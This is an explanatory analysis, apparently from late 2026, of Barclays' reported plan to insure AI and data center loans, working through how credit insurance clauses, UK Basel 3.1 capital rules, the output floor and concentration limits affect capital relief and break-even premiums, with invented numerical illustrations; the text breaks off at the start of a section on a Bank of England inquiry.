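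Even a policy that matches the length of the loan can become too short if the lenders extend the loan. If a project can't refinance in year five, for example, they may prefer to give it two more years rather than force a sale. Clifford Chance advises policyholders to ask insurers, before agreeing to a rescue, whether they will pay upfront and treat the borrower's later payments as recoveries, or insure the new schedule. If the bank and its insurers can't agree, an optional clause in the model form lets the bank claim as though the extension hadn't happened. Without such a clause, the new repayment date could fall after the cover has ended.

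### Why insurers want the bank to keep a share

A bank with 100% cover would have little reason to care whether the borrower repaid. It might lend carelessly or make little effort to recover the money after a default. Insurers can't easily monitor this because they don't manage the loan. In the example above, the bank still has $200 million of its own at stake, so it has good reason to pursue repayment, and more than half of anything it recovers goes to the insurers.

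The model form sets a minimum retained percentage, which the bank must keep at its own risk throughout. The bank can't insure that part elsewhere or hedge it with another contract. According to the notes, the aim is to share the "skin in the game".

The minimum share of the risk that the bank must keep can be smaller than the uninsured part of the loan. If a policy covers 60% of the loan and sets a minimum of 10%, for instance, the bank could look elsewhere for protection on the remaining 30%. An insurer that wants the bank to keep the whole 40% has to set the minimum at 40%.

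Even if a bank keeps a share of each loan, it may choose to insure the loans that worry it most. It may also have earned large fees for arranging a loan, which would offset some of the loss on a small retained share. Insurers therefore have to examine each loan themselves, and under the model form they acknowledge that they have made their own judgment of the borrower.

### What "more than 50%" means

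One source in the Claims Journal version of the story mentioned cover above 50% for some facilities, which most likely means an insured percentage of more than half on those loans. In the $500 million example, the bank would lose $98 million with an insured percentage of 51% and $20 million with one of 90%.

Either way, Barclays seems to have wanted more cover on those facilities than banks typically have. In IACPM's survey, insurers covered about 42% of the total value of the loans concerned at the end of 2024, and between 39% and 45% in each year from 2019. These figures are averages across many kinds of lending, so plenty of individual loans must have had more than 50%. Barclays may have been especially keen to reduce its risk on certain large loans, or it may have opened negotiations with a high request.

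The 50% figure applies to "some" of the facilities, so it doesn't mean that Barclays wanted to insure more than half of the whole $10 billion. For example, if the pool were exactly $10 billion and Barclays wanted 60% cover on $3 billion of it and 30% on the other $7 billion, the insurers would cover $3.9 billion, or 39% of the total. If Barclays wanted only 10% cover on the other $7 billion, they would cover $2.5 billion, or 25%. Both cases fit the report. The total could also be well over half if "some" means most of the facilities or if Barclays wanted similar cover on the rest.

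### Whether insurers pay claims

The available figures on claims come from an industry survey by IACPM, in which banks reported that insurers had paid 100% of their claims in 2023 and 2024. The answers carry some weight because customers would have reason to complain if an insurer refused to pay. But nobody verified them, and the published results don't show how many claims there were or how long payment took. Banks that use this insurance also have a reason to present it well, because they want regulators to treat it favorably.

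The insurance industry's own survey, the Lloyd's Market Association's *Annual Trade Credit Survey* (2026), covers policies held by banks and other regulated financial institutions. It reports that 136 claims worth $438.5 million were payable in 2025. Insurers did not pay four of these that year, worth $88.9 million or about a fifth of the total, because they were waiting for the authorities to clarify sanctions rules. They paid another three, worth $14.3 million, after the deadline. The association's press release, *Trade credit claims fall in volume but rise in value* (2026), attributes the late payments to payment processing "rather than disputes over coverage".

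These numbers can't be used to work out how often insurers dispute claims, because the survey includes only claims that the insurer was contractually required to accept. It would leave out a claim that an insurer successfully rejected because the bank had changed the loan without consent. IACPM's survey doesn't give a dispute rate either.

The survey also has very little data on loans like those to data centers. Despite its title, it covers some non-trade policies, but these produced only 10 of the 136 claims, worth $58.1 million in total. Most claims came from sub-Saharan Africa, many of them on public construction projects such as railways and roads, and the survey does not list data centers as an industry. From 2021 to 2025, there were 878 claims worth about $2.9 billion. The worst year was 2021, at just over $1 billion.

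Regulators have been cautious about the industry's good record. Atkins reports in *Credit insurance market braces for Basel 3.1* that the European Banking Authority found no case of a credit insurer in the European Union defaulting. The authority treated this as a shortage of data on what banks would lose in such a default, while the industry saw it as a sign of strength. Both views are reasonable, but the regulators' caution seems especially apt for data centers because the claims could be much larger. The $300 million payout in the example above would be more than five times all the non-trade claims in the 2025 figures combined.

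## How insurance lowers the capital a bank must hold

Insuring a loan frees capital by reducing how much the loan counts toward the bank's risk-weighted assets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets the conditions for this in the UK. Its version of Basel 3.1, the latest international bank capital rules, takes effect on 1 January 2027, about two months after Barclays' talks with insurers became public. The new rules would therefore apply for nearly all of a policy lasting several years.

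### Replacing the borrower's risk with the insurer's

The rules let a bank treat the insured part of a loan as though it had lent that money to the insurers. The rest of the loan keeps the borrower's weight. This treatment is known as substitution, and the sum is short:

RWA = E × [(1 − c) × borrower's weight + c × insurer's weight]

E is the exposure, which for a fully drawn loan is the amount the borrower owes, and c is the insured percentage. Under the PRA Rulebook, a bank gets the same result by splitting each loan into a covered and an uncovered part and weighting each separately.

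The capital rules were designed around guarantees and do not name credit insurance. Regulators have confirmed that such insurance can count as the equivalent of a guarantee, according to *Insurers in the securitisation market*, a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The bank loses money on the insured part of a loan only if the borrower defaults and the insurer also fails to pay, which is less likely than either event alone. Substitution is cautious in this respect, because the rules give no credit for the lower risk and assign the insured part the same risk weight as an ordinary loan to the insurer.

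### An illustration with $10 billion of loans

In this invented example, which does not use Barclays' terms, a bank has $10 billion of fully drawn loans with a risk weight of 100%. It insures 60% of each loan with insurers whose own risk weight is 50%. IACPM's *Finalisation of Basel 3 in the UK* (2023), the credit portfolio managers' response to the PRA's proposals, gives 50% as the weight for a company rated A.

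The uninsured $4 billion still adds $4 billion to risk-weighted assets, but the insured $6 billion adds only $3 billion, so the total falls from $10 billion to $7 billion. At a CET1 ratio of 13.5%, the middle of Barclays' guidance, the insurance reduces the capital the bank needs for these loans by $405 million, from $1.35 billion to $945 million.

The $405 million is small for a bank of Barclays' size. Removing $3 billion of risk-weighted assets would have raised the group's CET1 ratio from 14.1% to about 14.2%, based on its September 2025 figures.

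The amount of capital freed depends heavily on the borrower's risk weight. The Basel Committee, the group of regulators that writes the international standards, gives a project finance loan a weight of 130% until the project is operating and normally 100% afterwards. The PRA broadly follows the committee on this, according to Clifford Chance's *Basel 3.1* (2024). At 130%, the $10 billion of loans produces $13 billion of risk-weighted assets without insurance and $8.2 billion with it, so the policy frees $648 million of capital.

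Some data center loans may count as property lending instead, because the borrower repays them from rent. Clifford Chance puts the usual risk weight for land, development and construction loans at 150%. A bank would have to decide whether a half-built data center is more like a power station or an office block, and its decision could change the amount of capital freed by insurance by a quarter.

The table repeats the calculation for several borrower weights. The insured percentage, the insurers' weight and the CET1 ratio stay the same.

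| Borrower's weight | RWA without insurance | RWA with insurance | Capital freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a company rated A) | $5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |
| 70% | $7 billion | $5.8 billion | $162 million |
| 100% | $10 billion | $7 billion | $405 million |
| 130% (a project not yet operating) | $13 billion | $8.2 billion | $648 million |
| 150% (property construction) | $15 billion | $9 billion | $810 million |

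Insurance frees the most capital on the loans that regulators consider riskiest, and none when the borrower is as creditworthy as the insurer. Under these risk weights, a construction loan to a project company is a much better candidate for insurance than a credit line to a hyperscaler. Insuring a construction loan frees less capital once the data center opens, because the borrower's risk weight falls to 100%, but the policy and its premium may stay the same.

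The insurers' risk weight can also change. If rating agencies downgraded the insurers enough to raise it to 100%, a policy on loans that also have a 100% weight would free no capital, even though the insurers might still pay every claim.

### The tests a policy must pass

A policy can be good protection and still earn no capital relief. To count, it has to meet conditions in the PRA Rulebook, of which these matter most for credit insurance:

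- The insurer needs a credit rating from a recognized agency. If the bank uses its own models for the loan, it may rely on its own rating of the insurer instead.
- The policy must be enforceable in every relevant country. The bank must have an independent written legal opinion on this and show it to the PRA on request.
- The cover must be direct, and its extent "clearly defined and incontrovertible".
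- The insurer can't have a right to cancel or shorten the cover, or to change it to the bank's disadvantage, for reasons outside the bank's control.
- The price can't rise because the borrower's credit has worsened.
- No clause may let the insurer avoid paying on time because of something outside the bank's control.
- The bank must be able to claim without pursuing the borrower first.
- The policy must cover every kind of payment that the borrower owes. If it leaves some out, the bank must value the cover at less.

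The test applies to clauses "outside the bank's control," so it need not disqualify a policy for the model form's clauses on misleading the insurers or changing the loan without their consent, which the bank can avoid triggering. An exclusion for nuclear accidents is harder to reconcile with the test, since no bank can prevent one, and the bank's lawyers would have to satisfy themselves that a policy containing it still qualifies.

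The rules require payment in a "timely manner" but don't set a deadline in days for corporate loans. A bank therefore has to judge whether the model form's waiting period, followed by up to 180 days to assess the claim, is quick enough. The rules expressly allow an insurer to take over the borrower's future payments, so they are clearer about insurers that keep to the loan's original payment schedule.

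Clifford Chance calls fitting insurance policies to the rules for guarantees "a headache for banks and insurers alike". For example, if a policy has a deductible, the bank bears the first losses up to a set amount, and the much more complicated rules for securitizations apply. A policy that pays a fixed share of every loss avoids this.

The bank also has to keep assessing the borrower fully, as if it had no insurance.

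### Cover that ends before the loan

Cover that ends before the loan does still counts, but for less than its face value. The bank multiplies the insured amount by

(t − 0.25) / (T − 0.25)

where t is the number of years of cover left and T is the number of years left on the loan, up to a maximum of five. With three years of cover on five-year loans, the fraction is 2.75 / 4.75, or about 58%. In the main illustration the $6 billion of insurance would count as about $3.5 billion and free $234 million of capital instead of $405 million.

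The fraction then shrinks every year. Two years later, with one year of cover and three years of the loan left, it is 27%, and the policy frees only $110 million. In its last three months, the policy doesn't count at all. A policy shorter than the loan counts only if its original term was at least a year. If the insurer can choose to end the cover early, the bank must treat the earliest date the insurer could do so as the end of the policy.

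A bank that bought three-year cover to save on premiums would therefore lose part of the capital relief, as well as protection after the third year.

If a policy pays in pounds and the loan is in dollars, the bank normally has to reduce the value of the cover by 8%, because the pound could fall before the insurers pay.

### Which method applies to a project loan

The examples so far have used weights that regulators set. Large banks can also get permission to calculate some weights with their own models. This is called the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach.

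For project finance, an IRB bank starts with a method called slotting, in which it grades each loan and the grade determines a fixed risk weight. According to Clifford Chance, the factors that affect the grade include the deal's commercial features, its political and economic setting and the quality of its security. The usual weights in the Basel Committee's standard run from 70% for a strong project to 250% for a weak one. A bank can replace a slotted weight with the insurer's weight if the policy passes the tests, so the calculations in the table also apply to slotted loans.

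Under the PRA Rulebook, a bank needs permission to model project finance loans instead of slotting them into the regulator's risk categories. It can't use its own models for property loans repaid mainly from rent. Hyperscalers have annual revenue far above £440 million, so for a line of credit to one, the bank may estimate the probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower defaults within a year. It must use the regulator's figure for the loss given default (LGD), the share of the exposure that it expects to lose in a default.

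Barclays could therefore be using several methods across its AI loans. Nobody outside the talks knows which loans it hopes to insure, so its general disclosures can't show which methods apply to them.

### The internal-model formula

When a bank does use its own estimates, the weight comes from this formula:

Weight = 12.5 × LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × maturity adjustment

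The formula estimates the loss on a loan in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse, then subtracts the loss the bank expects in an average year. The bank must hold enough capital to cover the difference.

N gives the probability that a result falls below a given point on the normal distribution, or bell curve. G is its inverse and turns a probability into a point on the curve. R measures how closely the borrower's finances follow the wider economy, and for most companies it is about 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD). The maturity adjustment raises the capital required for longer loans. It equals (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where M is the maturity in years and b is (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².

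A hypothetical borrower with a PD of 1%, an LGD of 40% and a maturity of 2.5 years has an R of about 0.19. In the very bad year, the chance of default rises from 1% to about 14%. Because the bank loses 40% of the loan if the borrower defaults, its expected loss that year is 5.6% of the loan. Subtracting the 0.4% expected in an average year leaves 5.2%. The maturity adjustment raises this to about 6.6%, and multiplying by 12.5 gives a risk weight of 82%.

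For an insurer with a PD of 0.05%, an LGD of 45% and the same maturity, the chance of default in the bad year is about 2.8% and the weight is 27%. Both figures assume that the insurer has total assets of at least £79 billion. The rules treat financial firms of that size as more exposed to a general crisis and multiply R by 1.25. For a smaller regulated insurer with the same PD, the weight would be about 20%.

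With the larger insurers, the $10 billion of loans produces $8.2 billion of risk-weighted assets uninsured and $4.9 billion with 60% cover. At a 13.5% CET1 ratio, the policy frees about $446 million of capital. This is slightly more than in the main illustration because the insurer's risk weight is much lower, even though the borrower's is also lower.

A second, smaller benefit is that insurance lowers the expected loss on these loans from $40 million to about $17 million. A bank that uses models must deduct from its capital any expected losses that its provisions don't cover.

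### What changes on 1 January 2027

Until the new rules take effect, some banks can use their own models to estimate the share of their exposure they would lose if an insurer failed. They don't publish the results, but market sources told Atkins that estimates of 20% to 30% were not uncommon. Jean-Maurice Elkouby of the Dutch bank ING said there was "a wide range".

Under Basel 3.1, a bank can no longer set a low LGD based on its own modelling of how safe insurers are. Atkins describes the new requirement as a flat 45% for every UK bank that used the advanced method, but the final text in the PRA Rulebook is a little more flexible. It lets a bank use either the standard LGD for a direct claim on the insurer or the LGD that the loan would have without insurance.

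The table shows the effect on the same invented loans, which produce $8.2 billion of risk-weighted assets without insurance. Everything except the LGD stays the same.

| LGD used for the insurers | Insurers' weight | RWA with insurance | Capital freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | $4.0 billion | $567 million |
| 30% | 18% | $4.4 billion | $518 million |
| 40% (the loan's own LGD) | 24% | $4.7 billion | $470 million |
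| 45% | 27% | $4.9 billion | $446 million |

A bank that moved from 20% to 45% would still get about four-fifths of its previous capital relief from insuring these loans.

The change is far more damaging for safer loans. A borrower with a PD of 0.1% and an LGD of 40% has a risk weight of about 26%. Insuring 60% of $10 billion lent to such borrowers would free more than $110 million of capital if the bank could use a 20% LGD for the insurers. At 45%, the insurers' risk weight is slightly higher than the borrower's, so the policy frees nothing. The bank could instead use the loan's own LGD and save about $20 million, but that would be unlikely to cover the premiums on $6 billion of insurance.

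Bankers expect this to change what they insure. Elkouby told Atkins that insuring the safer, "more vanilla" exposures would no longer reduce required capital meaningfully, but insuring riskier ones still would. Silja Calac of Santander said for her bank "it will not work anymore". Carol Searle of the insurance broker Texel worried that banks would offer insurers only their worst risks.

If the loans Barclays wants to insure ever become known, they would give a clue to its motives. Capital relief would be a good reason to insure loans to neoclouds or unfinished projects. If the loans were mostly to Microsoft and Google, the bank would more likely be worried about lending too much to a few borrowers.

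Banks on the simpler methods have nothing to lose because they already use fixed figures for insurers. Basel 3.1 also does not raise capital requirements enough overall to explain the timing of Barclays' talks. The PRA estimated that its package would raise the capital requirements of major UK firms by less than 1% in total once fully in force, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes second near-final policy statement on implementation of the Basel 3.1* (2024). That is an average, and an individual bank could face a larger increase.

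Atkins and Clifford Chance both give a start date of January 2026, but the PRA later postponed it by a year because other countries' timetables were uncertain. The PRA's *PS1/26* (2026), which contains the final rules, made no substantive changes to the credit risk policy of September 2024.

### The argument over a fair LGD

Banks and insurers wanted a minimum loss given default (LGD) of 20% for credit insurance. Their main argument was that the 45% LGD is meant for a loan to an insurer, and a bank with a policy should recover more than a lender if the insurer fails. IACPM told the PRA that policyholders' claims rank ahead of an insurer's other debts under Solvency II, the European rules for insurers.

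IACPM also argued that the Basel Committee had not properly considered credit insurance, because banks used it much less when the committee was working on the standards. Elkouby added that insurers are safer in one way than the banks that usually provide guarantees, since an insurer's customers can't all withdraw their money at once.

The PRA was not persuaded, citing a lack of evidence that losses on insured loans justified anything below 45%. Clifford Chance reads the PRA's answer on ranking to mean that coming ahead of an insurer's general creditors doesn't help much, because most insurers have few of them.

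For example, an insurer might fail with $60 left, owing $95 to policyholders and $5 to other creditors. If all creditors took the same percentage loss, policyholders would lose 40% of what they were owed. Because policyholders are paid first, they would get the whole $60 and lose 37%. Priority would help them far more if the insurer owed $50 to policyholders and $50 to others, because it would reduce their loss from 40% to zero.

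The PRA's argument on ranking is stronger than the industry's, at least for insurers that owe nearly everything to policyholders. Its case for exactly 45% is weaker. That is the general figure for a claim of this kind, and the lack of failures that prevents the industry from proving 20% also makes it hard to show that 45% is right. A regulator in that position will usually choose the higher number, because if it is wrong, banks will hold too much capital rather than too little.

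The European Banking Authority reached a similar view in September 2024, finding no sufficient reason to depart from the Basel standard. If new evidence justified treating credit insurance differently, the PRA would prefer regulators to agree on the change internationally, according to Clifford Chance. IACPM had also asked for insurers to get the same risk weights as banks, which would be 30% instead of 50% for an A rating, but the PRA continues to treat insurers as companies.

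### Money that the borrower has not drawn

When a bank calculates the capital it needs for undrawn commitments, it counts only a percentage of the amount, called the conversion factor. Under the new rules, even a commitment the bank can cancel at any time will have a factor of 10%, up from zero.

Insurance on undrawn money is poor value under the UK rules. Suppose a bank has promised a company $1 billion, the company has drawn nothing and the conversion factor is 40%. The exposure is $400 million, which adds $400 million to risk-weighted assets at a risk weight of 100%. Insurance of $400 million would not cover all of it, though the bank might expect it to.

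Insuring $400 million of a $1 billion commitment would not bring the whole exposure down to the insurers' risk weight, because the PRA Rulebook compares the insurance with the full commitment. Only 40% is covered, so with insurers weighted at 50%, the risk weight falls to 80%, and risk-weighted assets on the $400 million exposure value fall to $320 million. The bank has to insure the full $1 billion to bring the weight down to 50% and risk-weighted assets to $200 million.

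A bank can get some capital relief by insuring part of the face value, but it must insure all of it to get full relief. The relief is small relative to the amount insured. At a 13.5% CET1 ratio, insuring this $1 billion commitment frees $27 million of capital, compared with $67.5 million for a drawn loan of the same size.

IACPM objected to this rule in 2023, but the PRA kept the requirement in its final rules. IACPM said the Basel standards contained no such requirement and that the insurer's payment would already depend on how much the borrower had drawn. It also complained that banks would have to buy as much protection for an undrawn commitment as for a drawn loan, despite the lower risk, and said revolving credit lines for large companies would be most affected. The objection seems reasonable if the premium depends on the full commitment. If insurers charge much less until the borrower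 draws the money, the rule costs the bank less than IACPM suggests.

Much AI lending starts out undrawn, so insurance frees less capital at first. If half the $10 billion in the main illustration were undrawn and the conversion factor were 40%, the same 60% cover would free about $284 million instead of $405 million. The figure would rise toward $405 million as the borrowers drew the rest.

### The output floor

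The last complication is the output floor, which applies to the whole bank. Regulators worried that banks' models were producing risk weights that were too low, so Basel 3.1 limits how far the models can reduce total risk-weighted assets. Under the PRA's *Appendix to PS1/26* (2026), a bank with permission to use models must use the higher of two numbers: the total its models produce, or 72.5% of the total under the standardised methods. For a group with its headquarters in the UK, such as Barclays, the comparison applies at group level.

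If the modeled total is comfortably above the floor, insurance lowers the bank's capital requirement by the full amount its models calculate. If the modeled total is below the floor, the models no longer affect how much capital the next loan requires, and insurance helps only by lowering the standardised total.

Suppose a bank's total is $340 billion under its models and $500 billion under the standardised methods. The floor is $362.5 billion, so the bank must use that figure. It then insures 60% of the $10 billion of loans from the earlier examples. The modeled total falls by $3.3 billion, which makes no difference because it was already below the floor. The standardised total falls by $3 billion, which lowers the floor by $2.2 billion. The policy frees about $294 million of capital, compared with $446 million if the bank could use its models alone.

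The floor rises to 72.5% in stages. When the PRA planned to begin in 2026, it expected to finish in January 2030, and it adjusted the stages after the delay. A bank that is not constrained by the floor in 2027 could therefore become constrained by it during a five-year policy and get less capital relief, even if the loans and insurers stayed the same.

The floor reduces the capital benefit of insurance less when projects are unfinished. At the standardised weight of 130%, insuring 60% of $10 billion in loans lowers the standardised total by $4.8 billion. A bank bound by the full floor would still free about $470 million of capital.

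## How much new lending the protection could allow

Nobody has reported a target for new lending, so any figure depends on assumptions about the loans, the insurers and the capital rules.

### Room under the capital rules

In the illustration with $10 billion of loans and 60% cover, insurance reduced risk-weighted assets by $3 billion. The bank could then make $3 billion of uninsured loans with a 100% risk weight before its capital ratio returned to its original level. If it insured the new loans on the same terms, each dollar lent would add only 70 cents to risk-weighted assets, so it could lend about $4.3 billion.

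Once insured, the $10 billion of existing debt still adds $7 billion to risk-weighted assets, so the insurance doesn't make room for another $10 billion of loans. Even if insurers with a 50% risk weight covered every dollar, risk-weighted assets would fall by only $5 billion. That would make room for another $10 billion of loans only if the bank fully insured those too, and insurers normally want it to keep a share of the risk.

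The table changes one assumption at a time. These are illustrations, not Barclays' terms.

| Assumption | Fall in RWA | New loans without insurance | New loans insured on the same terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main illustration | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 40% cover instead of 60% | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Old and new loans weighted at 70% | $1.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $2.1 billion |
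| Old and new loans weighted at 130% | $4.8 billion | $3.7 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Three-year cover on five-year loans | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion | $2.1 billion |

The last row is worse than it looks because the relief from short cover shrinks every year while the new loans stay the same size. A bank that used all $1.7 billion of room at the start would have only about $0.8 billion of relief left after two years, and would need roughly $124 million of extra capital to keep the same ratio.

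Much of the new lending would start out undrawn, which makes the room seem larger at first. At a conversion factor of 40%, $3 billion of room supports $7.5 billion of new commitments when the bank signs them. Once the borrowers draw all the money, the same loans need $7.5 billion of room.

The output floor affects new lending less than it affects the capital freed. For a bank constrained by the floor, the relief from the policy and the capital needed for a new loan both fall to 72.5% of their standardised amounts, so $3 billion of relief still supports $3 billion of loans.

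Insuring a loan also brings in no cash, unlike selling it, so the bank has to find other money for its next loan. This was probably not a problem for Barclays, whose loans equaled 75% of its deposits in June 2026, according to Barclays' *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

Insurance also does not improve the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures without adjusting them for risk. Barclays Bank PLC, the subsidiary that contains the investment bank, reported a ratio of 5.4% as of the end of September. The basic UK minimum is 3.25%, to which regulators add buffers, so the bank does not seem to have been close to this limit either.

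### Limits on one borrower or one sector

Concentration can stop a bank from making a sound loan even when it has plenty of capital.

Under the international standard, which the UK follows, a bank's exposure to one borrower or group of connected borrowers generally can't exceed 25% of its Tier 1 capital. Tier 1 is CET1 capital plus certain bonds that absorb losses. Barclays had about £52 billion of CET1 capital in June 2026, so its limit was at least £13 billion, or around $17 billion. Barclays would have been within the limit even if a single company had owed it $10 billion.

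Separate project companies may count as one borrower if they are likely to fail together, for example because they depend on rent from the same tenant. A bank can therefore be closer to the limit than a list of its borrowers suggests. Banks also tend to set their own limits for each borrower well below the legal maximum.

No equivalent legal cap applies to lending to a whole industry. Supervisors expect banks to control such concentrations and can require extra capital for them, but each bank decides how much to lend to a sector and how to measure that lending.

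For example, suppose a bank limits the uninsured portion of its data center loans to $20 billion and has reached that limit. It can't make another uninsured loan, however high its capital ratio. If it then insures 60% of $10 billion of its existing loans, its exposure falls to $14 billion, and it can make $6 billion of new uninsured loans. If it also insures 60% of every new loan, only 40% of each one counts toward the limit, so it can lend $15 billion instead.

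The same policy makes twice as much room under this cap as under the capital rules, because the insurers' risk weight doesn't matter. Insuring loans to a hyperscaler with a 50% risk weight would make just as much room under the cap, even though it would free no capital.

A bank has to stay within both its sector cap and its capital limit, so it may not be able to use all the room under the cap. Lending $15 billion with 60% cover would add $10.5 billion to risk-weighted assets. The first policy frees only $3 billion, so the bank would need about $1 billion of capital for the remaining $7.5 billion.

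Insurance is less useful to a bank that caps the full value of its loans. Such a cap is reasonable because insurers that have covered many data centers could get into trouble in the same downturn as the borrowers. Insurers also limit their exposure to the sector, so a bank can't count on getting the same cover for its next loan.

### Barclays' capital in 2026

At the end of June 2026, Barclays had a CET1 ratio of 14.3% and risk-weighted assets of £365 billion. The £1 billion share buyback it announced with its half-year results would lower the ratio to 14%. Anna Cross, the group finance director, said Barclays intended to stay around the top of its 13% to 14% target range until future regulation was clearer.

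The bank kept that range in its third-quarter results on 22 October and announced another £500 million buyback, according to onvista's *Barclays steigert Gewinn weniger als gedacht* (2026).

The buybacks are large compared with the capital that insurance might free. At a 13.5% CET1 ratio, £500 million of capital supports about £3.7 billion ($5 billion) of loans with a 100% risk weight, more than the $3 billion in the main illustration. July's £1 billion buyback would have supported about $10 billion of loans, as much as the smallest pool consistent with the Bloomberg story.

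Barclays could have made room for more lending by paying out less to shareholders. But by July it had announced £9 billion of the more than £10 billion it was aiming to return, and shareholders would have noticed if it had stopped the buybacks. Paying insurers could also cost less than the return shareholders expect on their equity.

Barclays expects regulatory changes to add £19 billion to £26 billion to its risk-weighted assets in 2027. The changes include Basel 3.1 on 1 January and a move to internal models at its US consumer bank in the second half of the year. If the bank's capital stayed the same, the increase would reduce a 14% capital ratio to between 13.1% and 13.3%.

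The 5% to 7% increase in risk-weighted assets is much larger than the increase of less than 1% in major firms' capital requirements that the PRA estimated Basel 3.1 would cause. The two figures measure different things, though, and the change at the US consumer bank has nothing to do with data centers. Barclays also expects the PRA to reduce the bank's Pillar 2A requirement, an extra capital requirement set for each bank, after each change. Still, the coming increase gives Barclays a better reason to economize on capital than the industry average suggests.

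Barclays should be able to absorb the expected increase without help from insurers. It generated capital worth 1.15 percentage points of its CET1 ratio in the first half of 2026. The $3 billion of relief in the illustration is about £2.2 billion, or roughly a tenth of the increase.

The investment bank has a tighter limit on risk-weighted assets than the group. Chief executive C.S. Venkatakrishnan told analysts in July that the investment bank would keep its risk-weighted assets stable at about £200 billion, which was about 55% of the group's total. In 2024 Barclays planned to reduce the investment bank's share from about 60% in 2023 to around 50% by 2026, mainly by expanding its other businesses. If the investment bank stays at £200 billion, the group's total would have to be £400 billion for that share to reach 50%.

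Barclays' investment bank probably holds the large data center loans made outside the UK. If so, those loans compete for space with its trading and other corporate lending, even when the group has capital to spare. A stronger dollar can also take up some of that space by raising the value of American loans in pounds. Cross said currency movements had caused about 40% of the investment bank's increase in risk-weighted assets over the previous year.

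Barclays was also under pressure to earn more from this fixed budget. Its investment bank's third-quarter income was £3.1 billion, against a forecast of £3.3 billion, as Norman (2026) reported in *Barclays to axe 5,000 jobs in 2026 after banking on AI savings*. The main disappointment was fixed income, currencies and commodities, which brought in £1.01 billion when analysts had expected £1.28 billion, according to 杨. Venkatakrishnan said, "I am disappointed, and you can be sure this will get my attention" (Business Standard, *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive*, 2026).

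### Which limit probably mattered to Barclays

Group capital probably did not limit Barclays' lending. The bank announced £1.5 billion of buybacks in three months, which would be unlikely if it lacked the equity for loans it wanted to make.

The investment bank's budget is a more plausible constraint. When an analyst asked about AI investment on the July call, Venkatakrishnan said Barclays had played a prominent role in some very large debt offerings by American hyperscalers and that people should expect this to continue. Cross added that the bank wanted to take such opportunities while keeping its "structural discipline" around the investment bank. Default protection would help Barclays do both by letting it lend more to AI projects without giving the investment bank a larger share of the group's capital.

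But the relief would be modest, at about 1% of the investment bank's £200 billion in the illustration. Barclays could free that much by trimming almost any of its other business. Unlike those cuts, the insurance would also remove $6 billion of AI credit risk.

For this reason, concentration looks like the tighter limit. The high cover Barclays reportedly wanted on some facilities is consistent with a bank overexposed to a few large loans, though it could also reflect high risk weights on those loans. The conclusion is tentative because nobody has reported that Barclays has a cap on data center lending or that it has reached one.

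### Whether the premium would pay

Whichever limit mattered, the insurance is worth buying only below a certain price. In an example with the same weights and capital ratio as the main illustration, a bank lends $500 million and insures 60% of the loan. Its margin is 2.5%, meaning it earns 2.5 percentage points more on the loan than it pays for the money.

Without insurance, the loan earns $12.5 million a year and requires $67.5 million of capital. Insurance reduces the loan's risk-weighted assets from $500 million to $350 million, which lowers the required capital by 30% to $47.25 million. The bank can therefore spend 30% of the loan's income, or $3.75 million a year, on insurance and still earn the same return on capital. The break-even premium is 1.25% a year on the $300 million insured.

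| | Uninsured | 60% insured at the break-even premium |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets | $500 million | $350 million |
| Capital at 13.5% | $67.5 million | $47.25 million |
| Income from the margin | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Premium | None | $3.75 million |
| Income after the premium | $12.5 million | $8.75 million |
| Income as a share of capital | 18.5% | 18.5% |

This leaves out expected losses, costs and tax. On the same basis, the break-even premium for any loan is:

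Break-even premium = margin × (1 − insurer's weight / borrower's weight)

The highest rate a bank can afford to pay for protection doesn't depend on the insured percentage or the capital ratio. A bank that insures 80% of the loan pays more in total than one that insures less, but it saves proportionately more capital.

The break-even premium depends heavily on the loan's margin. With the same weights, it would be 2.25% at the 4.5-point margin CoreWeave agreed to pay on one of its chip loans, but only 0.5% at a one-point margin, which is closer to what a strong company might pay. Insurers will presumably charge far more to cover CoreWeave, so a wide margin doesn't by itself make insurance a good deal.

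The break-even premium rises with the borrower's risk weight and falls as the insurers' weight rises. With the 2.5% margin, it is about 1.54% for a project that is not yet operating, which has a weight of 130%. Once the data center opens, the weight drops to 100% and the break-even premium to 1.25%, so protection bought at a fixed 1.4% would go from a gain to a small loss. The break-even premium is zero for a borrower with the same 50% weight as the insurers.

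Counting expected losses makes insurance more attractive. If the bank expects to lose 0.4% of the loan in an average year, insurance saves it about $1.2 million a year, ignoring the small chance that the insurers fail. Including expected losses both with and without cover raises the break-even premium from 1.25% to 1.45%.

The cost of running the loan has the opposite effect, because it reduces what the bank earns on its capital and so makes freeing capital less valuable. If that cost were 0.5% of the loan a year, the break-even premium would fall from 1.25% to 1%. The bank also has to pay for lawyers and for staff to manage the policy. Tax makes little difference to the comparison if the bank can deduct the premium from its taxable income.

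The calculation assumes that the bank can use the freed capital for another loan that earns just as much. If the bank leaves the capital unused, it saves only its expected losses and should pay at most about 0.4% for the protection, unless it also values being covered against a year of unusually large losses.

Barclays' investment bank might find a better use for the capital. In the second quarter, it earned income at an annual rate of 7.7% of its risk-weighted assets, and it aims to spend about 60% of income on costs. At those rates, the $150 million of risk-weighted assets freed in the example would earn about $4.6 million a year after costs, enough to pay a premium of 1.5%. The 7.7% is an average across trading, advice and lending in a strong quarter, and the next deal might earn less.

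A sector cap could justify paying much more for protection. Under the cap in the earlier example, each insured dollar lets the bank lend another dollar, so a bank with spare capital and no other use for it could pay up to the full 2.5% margin before it lost money. In practice capital is rarely free, so the real maximum is lower, but a bank at its sector cap can still rationally pay more than the capital savings alone are worth.

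### The Bank of England's inquiry into loan classification

On 19 October 2026, ten days before the story about insurers, the Financial Times reported on a separate question about Barclays' capital. It said the Bank of England was examining how Barclays classified some exposures to private credit, meaning loans made by investment funds rather than banks.

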